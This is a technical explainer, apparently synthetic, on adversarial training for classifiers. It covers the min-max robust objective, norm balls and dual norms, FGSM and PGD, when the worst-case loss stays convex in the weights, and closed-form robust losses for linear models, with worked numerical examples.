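# Convexity and tractability of adversarial training in the model's weights

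## What is the adversarial training objective, and what could make it easy or hard to minimise?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not ruin its predictions. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an accurate neural network could misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, reproduce a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after the addition of faint noise. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise seldom has this effect, because the change has to point in a particular direction. Adversarial training therefore looks for the most damaging small change to each training input and fits the model to the changed inputs. Feng and Paudice (2026),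 in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe it as the de facto approach to training robust models.

A model is a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as pixel brightnesses, into a prediction. Its weights $w$ are also numbers. A loss $\ell(f_w(x), y)$ measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer $y$. One example is the squared loss, $(f_w(x)-y)^2$. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. Ordinary training adjusts $w$ to make the average loss over $n$ training examples small.

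Adversarial training adds a perturbation set $\Delta$, which contains every change $\delta$ that an adversary may make to an input. Usually $\Delta$ holds all changes of size at most $\varepsilon$, the radius. The robust loss on example $i$ is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause:

$$\phi_i(w) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The robust objective is the average of these robust losses, and adversarial training tries to solve

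$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst $\delta_i$ for fixed weights, and the outer minimisation chooses weights to reduce the resulting loss. The order matters because the adversary responds to the weights, separately for each example.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this min-max problem the standard way to think about robust neural networks. Their version averages over the whole data distribution, approximated in practice by an average over samples, and they traced its form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. The objective is attractive because a small value guarantees robustness to every change in $\Delta$. If the robust cross-entropy loss on an example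 is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within $\Delta$, known or not yet invented, can alter the classification. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\Delta$. A small rotation of an image can change many pixels by a lot, so a model that withstands tiny pixel changes has no guarantee against it.

### Measuring the size of a change

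A norm measures the length of a vector, and the choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Three norms are most common in this subject. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

The set of all changes with norm at most $\varepsilon$ is called a ball, though only the l2 ball is round. In two dimensions the l2 ball is a disc. The l-infinity ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes, because each coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others. The l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, because the absolute changes to the coordinates may sum to at most $\varepsilon$, whether the adversary changes one coordinate or several. In three dimensions the l2, l-infinity and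 l1 balls are a sphere, a cube and an octahedron.

These sets differ much more in high dimension than they do in a two-dimensional picture. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around it has corners at Euclidean distance $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, so an adversary with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 can move the image 28 times as far in Euclidean distance as one with an l2 budget of 0.3.

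Every norm has a partner, its dual norm, which gives the largest value of the inner product $w\cdot\delta$ over all $\delta$ of norm at most 1:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta.$$

For $w = (3, -4)$, the $\delta$ in the unit l-infinity ball that maximises $w^\top\delta$ is $(1,-1)$, which gives $3+4=7$, the l1 norm of $w$. Over the unit l2 ball, the best $\delta$ points along $w$, so $(0.6,-0.8)$ gives 5, the l2 norm. Over the unit l1 ball, the best $\delta$ is nonzero only where $w$ has its largest absolute value, so $(0,-1)$ gives 4, the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the maximum is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and this identity gives the robust loss of a linear model a closed form.

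### Convexity, kinks and computational cost

A function $F$ of the weights is convex if, on the line between any two weight vectors $u$ and $v$, it never exceeds the straight-line average of its end values:

$$F\big(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v\big) \le \lambda F(u) + (1-\lambda)F(v) \quad \text{for all } 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

Convexity matters because it makes every local minimum a global one. Suppose $u$ is a local minimum and some distant $v$ has a lower value. The straight line from $F(u)$ to $F(v)$ slopes down, and $F$ lies on or below it, so points arbitrarily close to $u$ have values below $F(u)$, which is a contradiction. An algorithm that uses only the slope at its current point can therefore rely on it to search for a global minimum. Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) treats this step from local to global information as the key to minimising convex functions. A convex function need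 not have a minimum, though. For example, $e^{-w}$ is convex but keeps decreasing as $w$ grows.

Where a convex function has a kink, it has no gradient, and a subgradient takes the gradient's place. A vector $g$ is a subgradient of $F$ at $u$ if $F(v) \ge F(u) + g\cdot(v-u)$ for every $v$, which means that the line (or plane) with slope $g$ that touches the function at $u$ never goes above it. At the kink of $|w|$ at zero, any slope between $-1$ and $1$ is a subgradient. Software has to use one of them, and Feng and Paudice use 0, as the programming library PyTorch does. If zero is a subgradient at a point, that point is a global minimum. A function without kinks may also be smooth, meaning that for some constant $L$, the gradients at any $u$ and $v$ never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between $u$ and $v$. Smoothness lets an algorithm take steps of a fixed size without overshooting.

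An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, here the number of examples, inputs and weights and the digits needed to write them down. A problem is tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it to any fixed accuracy. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. These terms describe a problem's hardest instances. Mądry and colleagues use "tractable" more loosely, to mean that gradient methods reliably made progress in their experiments on particular networks and datasets.

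The outer minimisation over $w$ is easiest when the loss is convex in $w$, while the inner maximisation over $\delta$ is easiest when the loss is concave in $\delta$. If the loss is convex in $\delta$ instead, a maximum lies at a corner of the l-infinity box. For an MNIST image, that box has $2^{784}$ corners, about $10^{236}$. That is too many to check, so finding the exact maximum depends on some structure in the loss that identifies the right corner.

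### Approximating the worst case

For neural networks, practitioners usually settle for an approximate inner step. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, due to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. It replaces the loss near $x$ by its linear approximation. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then a change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, and maximising that over an l-infinity ball is the dual-norm calculation again. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the answer this way: move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign,

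$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

for a predicted increase of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The prediction is only as good as the linear approximation.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x^t),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ denotes projection, which returns the nearest point of the perturbation set around the original input. For an l-infinity ball this just means clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of where it began. (The name says "descent" although the steps climb the loss; they descend its negative.)

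Mądry and colleagues built their training procedure around PGD, and most later work starts from the same loop:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, start from a random point in the perturbation set and run PGD with the current weights.
3. Treat the resulting inputs as ordinary fixed data, and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on them.

On MNIST they let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale and ran 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, they let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale and ran 7 steps of size 2. Each step requires a new gradient, so a weight update on CIFAR10 took eight gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one.

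Step 3 ignores how the worst input changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as maxima, justifies this under conditions that neural networks do not fully meet. Separately, PGD may not find the worst allowed change in step 2, so the loss at the change it finds is only a lower bound on the robust loss. Zhao notes that when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation.

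### One weight and one data point

All of this is visible in an example small enough to do by hand. Let the model be $f_w(x) = wx$ with a single weight, and let the training set be one point, $x = 1$ with $y = 1$. Use the squared loss and let the adversary move $x$ by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The ordinary loss is $(w-1)^2$. The robust loss is the largest value of $(w(1+\delta)-1)^2$ over $-0.1 \le \delta \le 0.1$. For fixed $w$ this is a parabola in $\delta$ that opens upwards (or, at $w=0$, a constant), so an end of the interval attains the maximum, and

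$$\phi(w) = \max\big\{(0.9w-1)^2,\; (1.1w-1)^2\big\}.$$

| $w$ | Ordinary loss | Worst $\delta$ | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 | +0.1 | 2.4025 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.3025 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.0361 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 or +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | +0.1 | 0.0441 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | +0.1 | 0.4225 |

The ordinary loss is a single smooth parabola. The robust loss is the maximum of two parabolas, and it has kinks where they cross, at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. Just below $w = 1$ the model's prediction is too low, so the adversary increases the loss most by shrinking the input. Just above, the prediction is too high, so the adversary enlarges the input instead. This switch in the worst $\delta$ makes the slope jump from $-0.18$ to $0.22$ at $w = 1$. The kinks come entirely from taking the maximum, since each parabola is smooth. If $\delta$ were instead drawn uniformly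 from the interval, the average loss would be $(w-1)^2 + w^2/300$, which has no kink.

The slope of the robust loss increases from left to right, so the function is convex, and every number between $-0.18$ and $0.22$ is a subgradient at $w=1$. Zero is among them, so $w=1$ is the global minimum, with value 0.01. An algorithm that starts there may still move away. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) describes the usual method for a maximum of convex functions, which is to take the gradient of any one function that attains the maximum. Here that gives $-0.18$ or $0.22$, never 0. With a step size of 0.1, choosing $-0.18$ moves the weight from 1 to 1.018 and raises the robust loss from 0.01 to about 0.0144. The next step takes the weight back past the kink at $w=1$.

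FGSM also fails at this point. At $w = 1$ and $x = 1$ the prediction is perfect, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero, and so is its sign. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged and gives a loss of 0, but the true robust loss is 0.01. PGD from a random start would almost surely begin slightly to one side and move to an end of the interval. At $w = 0.5$, FGSM finds the worst input exactly.

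The order of the min and the max also affects the loss here. If the adversary had to choose $\delta$ first, the weight $w = 1/(1+\delta)$ would fit the moved point perfectly and the loss would be 0. Because the weight is chosen first, the lowest worst-case loss is 0.01.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the robust objective is convex in the weights $w$ depends on how the loss and the model vary with $w$. A function can be convex even if nobody has an efficient way to evaluate it.

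The inner maximum is taken over $\delta$ with the weights $w$ fixed. Whether an algorithm can compute it depends on the number of inputs, the norm and how the model's output varies with its input. Even if an algorithm could compute it exactly at every $w$, the objective could still have poor local minima as a function of $w$.

Even a convex objective with an easy inner maximum can take many steps to minimise if it has kinks, or if the step size suits only some regions of the weights. The one-weight example is convex, and two evaluations give its worst case exactly, but gradient steps of fixed size keep jumping back and forth across its minimum.

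## When is the worst-case loss convex in the weights?

In the one-weight example, the robust loss is convex because it is the larger of two convex parabolas. The maximum of any number of convex functions, even infinitely many, is also convex. For a fixed perturbation $\delta$, let $\ell_\delta(w) = \ell(f_w(x+\delta), y)$ be the loss on the perturbed input as a function of the weights alone. If $\ell_\delta$ is convex for every $\delta$ in the perturbation set $\Delta$, then the robust loss $\phi(w) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell_\delta(w)$ is convex too.

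To prove it, take any two weight vectors $u$ and $v$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For every $\delta$ in $\Delta$,

$$\ell_\delta\big(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v\big) \;\le\; \lambda\,\ell_\delta(u) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_\delta(v) \;\le\; \lambda\,\phi(u) + (1-\lambda)\,\phi(v).$$

The left inequality holds because $\ell_\delta$ is convex, and the right one because $\phi$ is never smaller than $\ell_\delta$. The last expression does not depend on $\delta$, so the bound also holds for the $\delta$ that maximizes the left-hand side, where it equals $\phi(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v)$. This shows that $\phi$ is convex. The robust objective is an average of these convex robust losses, so it is also convex.

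The proof doesn't depend on the shape of $\Delta$, which could be an l2 ball, an l-infinity box, a dozen rotations of a photograph or a list of misspellings, and may differ between training examples. In *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) train a group of linked learners, each with its own norm and radius, and the combined objective is still convex if every learner's loss is. They cite Danskin's theorem for this, although the argument above involves no derivatives. The loss also doesn't have to be concave in $\delta$, because concavity affects only how hard the worst input is to find.

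The set $\Delta$ does have to be independent of the weights, because otherwise a change available at the midpoint might not be available at $u$ or $v$. The maximum also has to be exact. In the one-weight example, the loss at FGSM's output equals the robust loss everywhere except at $w=1$, where it drops to 0. That function is not convex, because it is 0 at $w=1$ and 0.0149 at $w=1.02$, but 0.0123 at $w=1.01$, which is above the average of 0.0074.

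### Strong convexity survives and smoothness does not

A function is strongly convex with constant $\nu > 0$ if subtracting $\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ from it leaves a convex function. Such a function curves upwards in every direction and has exactly one minimiser. If every $\ell_\delta$ is strongly convex with the same $\nu$, then each $\ell_\delta(w) - \tfrac{\nu}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ is convex. The maximum of these functions over $\delta$ is $\phi(w) - \tfrac{\nu}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, which is therefore also convex, so $\phi$ is strongly convex with constant $\nu$.

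Strong convexity at the original input is not enough, because the constant has to hold at every changed input. In the one-weight example, the ordinary loss $(w-1)^2$ is strongly convex. But if the radius grows from 0.1 to 1, the adversary can move the input from 1 to 0, where the model predicts 0 whatever its weight. The robust loss becomes $\max\{1, (2w-1)^2\}$, which equals 1 for every $w$ between 0 and 1. It is still convex, but it is not strongly convex and has no single best weight. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ restores strong convexity at any radius, since the penalty does not depend on the input.

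Smoothness is lost at the kinks. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, bound the damage. Suppose the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights changes by at most $L_w$ per unit of change in the weights and by at most $L_x$ per unit of change in the input. Then the gradients of the robust loss at $u$ and $v$ differ by at most

$$L_w\|u-v\| + 2\varepsilon L_x.$$

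The extra term appears because the worst inputs for $u$ and for $v$ can be on opposite sides of the ball, $2\varepsilon$ apart, however close $u$ and $v$ are. In the one-weight example at $w=1$, the slope changes by at most 2.4 per unit of input, so the formula allows a jump of $0.2 \times 2.4 = 0.48$, and the actual jump is 0.40. Cao and colleagues derive a bound of the same form and had to rework the usual convergence proofs, which assume smoothness. The bound on the size of the slope, however, carries over unchanged, since if the ordinary loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights, so does the robust loss.

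### Which models and losses qualify

The usual way to meet the condition is to combine a loss that is convex in the model's output with a model that is linear in its weights,

$$f_w(x) = w\cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is a list of fixed functions of the input. Moving the input to $x+\delta$ changes the numbers that multiply the weights. The output is still linear in $w$, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. The functions in $h$ can be as irregular as one likes.

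| Model | Fixed functions of the input | Weights in training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and generalised linear | The coordinates of $x$ | One per coordinate |
| Polynomial | Products of powers of the coordinates | The coefficients |
| Kernel | Similarity of $x$ to each of several fixed points | One per point |
| Random features | Outputs of a first layer with random weights that never change | The output weights |
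| Last layer of a network | Outputs of the frozen earlier layers | The last layer's weights |

A generalised linear model relates the expected value of the answer to the score $w\cdot x$ through a fixed function. Linear regression, logistic regression (for yes/no answers) and Poisson regression (for counts) are examples. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) shows that linear and logistic regression satisfy the conditions of its statistical results, one of which is convexity in the weights. For linear regression with squared loss, *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) writes the worst case in closed form, as the square of the sum of the absolute error and a norm of the weights, and checks that this formula is convex for every lp norm with $p$ from 1 to infinity. The maximum rule doesn't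 require a closed form, so it also covers the rows of the table that have none.

In the last row, the adversary still changes the pixels, and the change passes through the frozen layers in a complicated way, but the robust loss is convex in the last layer's weights. This is generally no longer true once training also adjusts the earlier layers.

The robust loss can be convex in the weights even when finding the worst input is a nonconcave problem. For example, let $f_w(x) = w_1x + w_2x^2$, with one training point $x=0$, $y=0$, squared loss and perturbation radius 1. The ordinary loss is 0 for all weights. The worst input is $1$ or $-1$, depending on the signs of the weights, so the robust loss is $(|w_1|+|w_2|)^2$, which is convex. At $w = (1,-1)$, the loss as a function of the input is $(x-x^2)^2$, which has a local maximum of 0.0625 at $x=0.5$ and a global maximum of 4 at $x=-1$. A gradient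 attack that starts at 0.3 climbs to 0.5 and stops there, where the loss is only 1/64 of the robust loss. In high dimension, finding the exact worst input for polynomial and kernel models can be intractable.

The squared, absolute, logistic, cross-entropy and hinge losses are all convex in the model's output $f$, where the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-yf)$ for labels $y=\pm1$. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, is not convex. For a linear classifier with one weight $w$, input $x=1$ and correct label $+1$, the loss is 1 at $w=-3$ and 0 at $w=1$. Convexity would require it to be at most $1/2$ at the midpoint $w=-1$, but it is 1 there. No nonconstant loss that is bounded above can be convex, because a convex function on the whole line that is bounded above must be constant. This rules out, for example, the squared difference between a label and a predicted probability,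 as a function of the score used to compute that probability.

A score that is convex in the weights, but not linear, doesn't guarantee a convex loss for both labels, because a classifier's loss rises with the score for one label and falls with it for the other. For example, the score $\max(w_1\cdot x,\, w_2\cdot x)$ is convex in the weights. The logistic loss for label $-1$ increases with this score and stays convex in the weights, but the loss for label $+1$ does not. For label $+1$, the loss is about 0.007 when the two inner products are 5 and $-5$, or $-5$ and 5, but it is 0.69 at the midpoint of those two weight settings, where both inner products are 0.

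### Convexity without the condition

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Consider a model with one weight $\theta$ and output $\theta^2x$, and let the loss be the output. At $x=-0.5$ the ordinary loss is $-0.5\,\theta^2$, which is concave and has no minimum. With radius 1 the adversary can choose any input from $-1.5$ to $0.5$. Since $\theta^2$ is never negative, the largest input always maximizes the loss, so the robust loss is $0.5\,\theta^2$, which is convex with its minimum at $\theta=0$. Most of the functions $\ell_\delta$ are concave here, but none of those attains the maximum except at $\theta=0$, where all the $\ell_\delta$ are equal.

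For a general radius $\varepsilon$, the robust loss is $(\varepsilon-0.5)\,\theta^2$, which is convex when $\varepsilon \ge 0.5$. A loss equal to the output is artificial, and we should not expect a larger radius to make the robust loss of a real network convex. But the example shows that a nonconvex ordinary loss does not imply a nonconvex robust loss.

### Where the weights spoil convexity

With a standard loss, convexity already fails for the smallest two-layer network, $f(x) = vwx$, which is a linear model written with two weights. With the squared loss, $x=y=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust loss depends on the weights only through their product $p=vw$, and as a function of $p$ it is the robust loss from the one-weight example. At $(v,w)=(1,1)$ and at $(-1,-1)$, the product is 1 and the robust loss is 0.01. At their midpoint, $(0,0)$, the product is 0 and the robust loss is 1, but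 convexity would require it to be at most 0.01.

The ordinary loss at the same three points is 0, 0 and 1, so the loss is nonconvex even without an adversary. The model still represents all lines through the origin, as the one-weight model does, and only the way the weights describe those lines has changed. The nonconvexity does little harm here, because every local minimum is global and lies on the curve $vw=1$. The point $v=w=0$ is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

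The same obstacle arises in larger networks. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units has output $\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Reordering the units changes the weights but not the function, so the robust objective stays the same. Averaging the weights over all the orderings gives every unit the same weights, which makes the network equivalent to one with a single hidden unit. If the robust objective were convex in the weights, this averaged network would do at least as well as the original. So convexity fails, at any radius, whenever several units can achieve a lower robust objective than one unit can. With smooth activations, the robust objective can still be weakly convex, meaning that it becomes convex when a fixed multiple of the squared norm of the weights is added.

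### Convex in the prediction function

The maximum rule also applies if one treats the whole prediction function as the variable. A mixture of two functions $f$ and $g$ predicts $\lambda f(x+\delta) + (1-\lambda)g(x+\delta)$ at the changed input $x+\delta$, so the prediction there is linear in the function. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the loss at each $\delta$ is convex in the function, and therefore so is the robust loss. This holds for neural networks as well as linear models. Nonconvexity in the weights comes from the map from weights to functions. Averaging weights is the same as averaging predictions when that map is linear, but can give a very different model when it isn't.

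In the two-weight example, averaging the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ gives a model that always predicts 0, while averaging the two models' predictions gives $f(x)=x$ again, with robust loss 0.01. More generally, if the loss is convex in the outputs, an ensemble that averages the outputs of several networks has a robust loss no higher than the average of their robust losses. But the ensemble is usually a bigger network, and there may be no network of the original size that computes the same function.

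### Binary classifiers and the adversarial total variation

Working with functions directly can even make the 0-1 loss manageable. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, dispense with weights. Their classifier is any set $A$ of inputs, with label 1 inside it and label 0 outside. The robust risk of $A$ is the probability that a data point has some input within distance $\varepsilon$ on which the classifier is wrong. They show that it splits exactly:

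$$\text{robust risk}(A) = \text{ordinary risk}(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A).$$

The last term is the probability that the classifier gets a point right but the point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the wrong side, where the adversary can push it. These points lie in a thin strip along the boundary of $A$. The probability of such a strip, divided by its width, behaves like the length of the boundary weighted by the amount of data near it, so Bungert and colleagues call $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter.

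The name fits in the limit of small radii. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) proves that, under conditions on the data, adversarial training as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0 selects a classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those with the lowest ordinary error. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Krasnopolsky and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this in two dimensions, using data that leave the best classifier undetermined in a strip between the classes. Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary through the strip. Adversarial training and an explicit perimeter-type penalty both produced short boundaries, with parts parallel to the axes.

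Sets have no averages, so convexity has no direct meaning for them. Bungert and colleagues replace the set by a soft classifier $u$, a function with values between 0 and 1, and use the loss $|u(x)-y|$. For label 0 the robust loss is the largest value of $u$ within reach of $x$, and for label 1 it is 1 minus the smallest. Both are convex in $u$ by the maximum rule. The robust risk splits as before, into the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)$, where

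$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{y=0}\big(\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)} u - u(x)\big) + \mathbf{1}_{y=1}\big(u(x) - \inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)} u\big)\Big].$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ball around $x$. This quantity, the adversarial total variation, measures how much $u$ varies over the points the adversary can reach from the data.

The convex problem has the same minimum value as the hard problem it replaces, whereas such a replacement usually gives only a bound. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $A_t$ be the set where $u\ge t$. For a point with label 0, the largest value of $u$ in the ball equals the fraction of thresholds for which $A_t$ intersects the ball, which are the thresholds at which the adversary can make $A_t$ misclassify the point. A similar argument works for label 1. The robust risk of $u$ is therefore the average of the robust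 risk of $A_t$ over all thresholds. Some $A_t$ does at least as well as this average, so no soft classifier beats the best set, and thresholding an optimal $u$ produces an optimal set.

Bungert and colleagues discuss a case with two equally likely points, $-1$ with label 0 and $1$ with label 1. For $\varepsilon=1.5$ the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them overlap, and any label a classifier gives to the overlap is wrong for one of the points, so the robust risk is at least one half. Setting $u=\tfrac12$ everywhere also gives a robust risk of one half. Thresholding this $u$ below one half gives the classifier "always 1", and thresholding it above one half gives "always 0". Each is wrong on one of the two points.

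This depends on letting $u$ be any function. If $u$ has to be a step function with a straight boundary, or the output of a network of fixed size, a mixture of allowed functions need not be allowed, and the argument fails. The result also depends on the loss. Bungert and colleagues warn that for cross-entropy, the soft problem and the problem over sets may have different solutions.

An algorithm that minimises over $u$ needs subgradients of the total variation. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) derives them. The largest value of a continuous $u$ on a ball equals its largest average over all probability distributions on the ball, since a distribution may put all its mass on a maximiser. The adversary can therefore choose a distribution of destinations for each $x$ instead of a single worst input. The paper calls such a family of distributions a random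 walk, because each one describes a random step from $x$. For a fixed pair of walks, one per label, the average change in $u$ over the step is linear in $u$. The total variation is the maximum of these linear expressions over all pairs of walks whose steps stay within $\varepsilon$.

A linear expression that attains the maximum is a subgradient. For label 0, it equals the mass that arrives at each place minus the mass that leaves it, divided by $\varepsilon$. For label 1, the sign is reversed. When we multiply by $\varepsilon$ and add a subgradient of the ordinary risk, the departures cancel. The result is positive where the adversary sends points with label 0 and negative where it sends points with label 1, so lowering the robust risk means lowering $u$ at the former places and raising it at the latter. This is the function-space version of a training step on the worst inputs.

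The explicit description holds for continuous $u$ on a compact space. In the larger space of bounded functions, where the minimisers lie, a subgradient may not be given by a density. Bungert and Schmitt consider $u(x)=1-|x|$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, with radius 1 and evenly spread data of label 0. Every ball contains 0, where $u$ peaks, so the adversary moves all the data to that point, and no density can describe mass concentrated at a point.

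They suggest a primal-dual algorithm as the natural next step. It would alternate between improving $u$ and improving the walks, as established methods do for the classical total variation in image denoising. Such a method works on a discretised input space, and dividing each pixel's range into only ten intervals would give $10^{784}$ cells for MNIST images. Beyond a few dimensions $u$ needs a compact description, and if that description is a neural network, the map from weights to functions is again nonconvex.

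## What does the robust objective look like for linear models, and which weights minimise it?

For a linear model, the worst case has an exact formula. Changing an input $x$ by $\delta$ changes the score $w\cdot x$ by $w\cdot\delta$. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The ball is symmetric about zero, so the smallest value is $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and every value in between is possible too. The adversary can therefore move the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in either direction, and the search over the $d$ coordinates of $\delta$ becomes a search over one number.

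In binary classification with labels $y=\pm1$, the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$ never increase as the margin $m$ grows, so the worst input is the one with the smallest margin. That smallest value, the robust margin, is $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and for any such loss $\ell$

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\ell\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

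This step requires only that the loss be monotone, so the formula holds even for the 0-1 loss. When $\ell$ is convex, the robust loss is also convex in the weights because it is a maximum of convex functions.

In regression the quantity of interest is the error $r=y-w\cdot x$. A change in the input turns it into $r-w\cdot\delta$, whose absolute value is at most $|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The adversary reaches this bound by pushing the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Since squaring is increasing on nonnegative numbers,

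$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that any convex loss of the score, monotone or not, reaches its maximum at one of the two ends of the interval. Evaluating the loss at both ends therefore always finds the maximum, and if the loss is monotone, the right end is known in advance.

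### A worked example

Let $w=(3,-4)$, $x=(1,0)$, $y=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The margin is 3, and the dual norms of $w$ are 7, 5 and 4 for l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks.

| Attack norm | Worst change | Robust margin | Logistic loss | Radius at which the margin reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0, 0) | 3 | 0.049 | – |
| l-infinity | (−0.1, 0.1) | 2.3 | 0.096 | 0.43 |
| l2 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.60 |
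| l1 | (0, 0.1) | 2.6 | 0.072 | 0.75 |

The l1 adversary spends its whole budget on the second input because that input has the largest weight, even though it was 0 before the attack. The last column is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary in the attack norm, which equals the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

If the loss is not monotone, the adversary can make the classifier more confident in the correct answer. With the same numbers, the squared loss $(1-w\cdot x)^2$ treats a score of 3 for a label of 1 as an error of 2, even though the classification is right. The worst l-infinity change then raises the score to 3.7, for a loss of 7.29, whereas lowering it to 2.3 would give a loss of only 1.69.

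Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write the worst change for any norm in terms of a subgradient of $\|w\|_*$. For the logistic and hinge losses, this change depends on the label and the weights but not on $x$, so the same change is worst for every example in a class. FGSM finds it exactly under the logistic loss and an l-infinity attack. Under the hinge loss FGSM can miss it, because the gradient is 0 wherever the margin is above 1. In the example above, the margin at the original input is 3, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, but the worst change with $\varepsilon=0.3$ lowers the margin to 0.9 and raises the hinge loss to 0.1.

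### From formula to convex program

Once the inner maximisation has gone, standard software can minimise the robust objective. For the hinge loss and an l-infinity attack, the problem is

$$\min_{w,u,\xi}\ \frac1n\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge0,\quad \xi_i\ge1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\sum_j u_j,\quad -u_j\le w_j\le u_j.$$

The extra variables $u_j$ stand in for $|w_j|$, since a larger $u_j$ can only raise the objective. The problem is a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. It has $n+2d$ variables, so training on 10,000 MNIST images from two classes involves 11,568 variables.

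The l2 attack needs the constraint $\|w\|_2\le t$, which linear inequalities cannot express exactly but a second-order cone program allows. A quadratic program keeps linear constraints but minimises a convex quadratic function.

| Attack norm | Penalty norm | Constraints for the penalty | With hinge loss | With squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | l1 | $-u_j\le w_j\le u_j$, $\ \sum_j u_j\le t$ | Linear program | Quadratic program |
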